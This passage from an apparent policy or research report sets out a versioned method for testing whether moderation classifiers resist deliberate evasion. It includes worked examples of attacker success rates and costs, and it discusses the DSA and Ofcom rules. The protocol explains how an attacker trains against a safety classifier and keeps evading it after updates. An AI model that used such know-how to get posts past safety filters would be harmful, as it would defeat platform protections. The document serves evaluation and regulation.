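Part of the method comes from Ares, Ahmed and colleagues' framework for studying attack and defence as a turn-based game. One side stays fixed while the other moves, and the game ends when the attacker fools the classifier, the defender detects the attack or time runs out. The tester can penalise an attacker for being detected. Ahmed and colleagues never retrained their models during an attack, so a moderation test has to add updates to the defence.

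1. Save each version of the classifier with its release date, threshold and rules. If the classifier is a language model that follows a written policy, save the policy as well. Measure each version's false positive rate.
2. Collect separate practice and test posts for each version. Use only test posts that the version flags in their original form, and keep one control set for all versions.
3. Train the attacker on the first version with a fixed query budget. Count every query and every flag.
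4. Attack the first version, then use the same attacker on the later ones without retraining it. This shows how quickly its knowledge goes out of date.
5. Repeat the attack on the later versions, but let the attacker retrain after each update with a smaller budget. Replace the classifier on its historical release date, even if the attacker hasn't finished.
6. Apply the platform's posting limits throughout, and close the attacker's account after the usual number of flags. If the attacker opens a new account, add its price to the cost.
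7. Run an attack that needs no training on every version for comparison.
8. Have people check whether the successful posts kept their meaning. Report the success rate and cost for each version, and how long it took until evasion stopped working.

The tester has to define "stopped working" in advance, for example as a success rate below 50%. If the attacker's success rate is still above that level when the last version ends, the result is censored, and the report should give the duration as, for example, "more than 42 days" instead of "42 days".

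In the following invented example, three versions of the classifier are each in use for 14 days, and all have the same false positive rate. The attacker alters 1,000 posts per version, with up to 20 queries per post. Training the attacker on version 1 takes 20,000 queries, and retraining it after each update takes 4,000. All altered posts that evade the classifier keep their meaning.

| Version | Days in use | Success of untrained attack | Success of attacker trained only on version 1 | Success of attacker retrained after updates |
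|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–14 | 25% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 15–28 | 25% | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 29–42 | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The untrained attack does equally well against versions 1 and 2, so version 2 doesn't seem harder to evade in general. The drop from 80% to 30% therefore suggests that the attacker had learned weaknesses specific to version 1. Version 3 is harder even for the untrained attack. Under the 50% definition, evasion stops working on day 15 without retraining and on day 29 with it.

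The next table gives the costs for the attacker that retrains, assuming that the classifier flags half of the training queries and every attack query except the successful ones, and that the platform closes an account after seven flags.

| Version | Training queries | Attack queries | Successes | Queries per success | Accounts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 8,000 | 800 | 35 | 3.1 |
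| 2 | 4,000 | 12,000 | 600 | 27 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 18,000 | 200 | 110 | 14.1 |

A frozen test of version 1 that left out the training would give 8,000 / 800, or 10 queries per success. Over all three versions, the attacker uses 66,000 queries for 1,600 successes, or about 41 each, so the frozen test understates the queries needed per success by a factor of about four. At 8 cents per account, a success costs about 25 cents against the first two versions and $1.13 against the third. An advertiser who earns 50 cents per published post would lose money against the third version and have to find a cheaper attack or give up.

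The tester can also use the test to estimate the share of learning that survives an update, which was missing from the earlier update model. The tester trains a new attacker from scratch on version 2 and records how many queries it needs to reach the same 60% success rate. If it needs 10,000 queries, the experienced attacker's 4,000 is 60% fewer, so about 60% of the learning survived.

Replayed old versions don't adapt to the test attacker. The platform trained version 2 on the evasions it noticed at the time, which may have looked nothing like this attacker's. A real platform might notice the new evasions and respond to them. The tester can imitate this by retraining a private copy on some of the successful posts after the platform's usual delay, much as in the experiments with several rounds of human attackers. It would be reasonable to report the results for both the copy and the saved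 versions, since the saved versions are what the platform released.

Outsiders rarely have access to a platform's old classifiers. They can instead test successive releases of a downloadable moderation model, but these won't include the platform's private training data or its penalties. For a live service, they can repeat the same attack on new posts every few weeks and use a control set to detect changes. That would show whether evasion is getting harder, but not always which part of the defence caused the change.

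### What published outcome measures leave out

Some platforms publish the share of all views that go to rule-breaking posts, often called prevalence. They estimate it by having people judge the posts in a random sample of views. The estimate covers the whole live defence and gives more weight to a post that a million people saw than to one that nobody read, which an evasion test doesn't do.

But the result depends on how hard attackers try as well as how well the classifier resists them. In a simplified form,

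share of views = attempted posts × share that get through × average views per post that gets through / all views.

The invented figures below are for a platform with a billion views a month, where each rule-breaking post that gets through receives 100 views.

| Month | Attempted posts | Share that get through | Views of rule-breaking posts | Share of all views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 0.010% |
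| 2 | 20,000 | 5% | 100,000 | 0.010% |
| 3 | 2,000 | 30% | 60,000 | 0.006% |

In the second month, the defence becomes twice as hard to get past, but attackers double their efforts and the published figure stays the same. In the third month, the defence becomes six times easier to get past, yet the figure improves because most attackers have lost interest. A change in the recommendation system could also change the figure by giving rule-breaking posts more or fewer views.

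Counts of removed posts are even less informative. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* argues that nobody can evaluate an automated system by counting its actions, because recognising its mistakes takes human judgement. Posts that evade the classifier aren't counted as removals, so if removals fall by half, attackers may have stopped posting or found a disguise that works.

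A platform could combine its outcome measure with a versioned test. If the share of views rises while the test results stay the same, more people may be trying to evade the classifier, or evaders may have found a method the test doesn't include.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to report on their moderation at least once a year, with exceptions for most small companies. Under Article 15, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation, and any safeguards. The article doesn't require services to report how the system performs when people try to evade it.

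The law doesn't define accuracy either. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out that it doesn't specify the test data or who decides the correct answer, and that the share of correct decisions is a poor measure when rule-breaking posts are rare. Accuracy can stay high even when a simple disguise defeats the classifier, as happened with the 2004 spam filter. According to the European Commission, services now use a common template that makes it easier to compare figures such as the number of moderation decisions they take. Comparing their robustness would also require testing them against the same attack.

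*From Reports to Reality* (2025) lists further duties for the largest platforms, including assessing the risks their services create (Article 34) and undergoing independent audits (Article 37). Article 34 also requires platforms to consider how intentional manipulation of the service affects those risks, which could well include evading moderation. Article 35 lists testing and adapting algorithmic systems as one way to reduce the risks. An auditor therefore has grounds to ask for an evasion test, but the DSA doesn't prescribe an attacker, a budget or a minimum result.

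Ofcom, the United Kingdom's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act. Its *Statement* (2026), published on November 16, recommends that certain services use technology that can detect previously unknown images of child sexual abuse. It also extends the use of hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. The summary of these decisions includes no test against deliberate evasion. It does recommend that services ban users who share child sexual abuse material and penalise those who share other illegal content, so an attacker would risk a ban or another penalty when queries are flagged.

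The new duties should take effect from early 2027 if Parliament approves them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*. Ofcom plans to consult next spring on requiring services to use technology against a broader range of harms. It is also considering telling certain services which tools to use.

Ofcom has a separate power to require technology that detects terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. Ofcom's *Consultation* (2024) proposed minimum accuracy standards for accrediting such technology, and its *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) followed in May. Testing against such a standard can measure resistance to evasion only if the test material includes content altered to escape detection. Even then, a product that passes may perform differently after its next update, so an accreditation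 would have to specify which version was tested and when the supplier must repeat the test.
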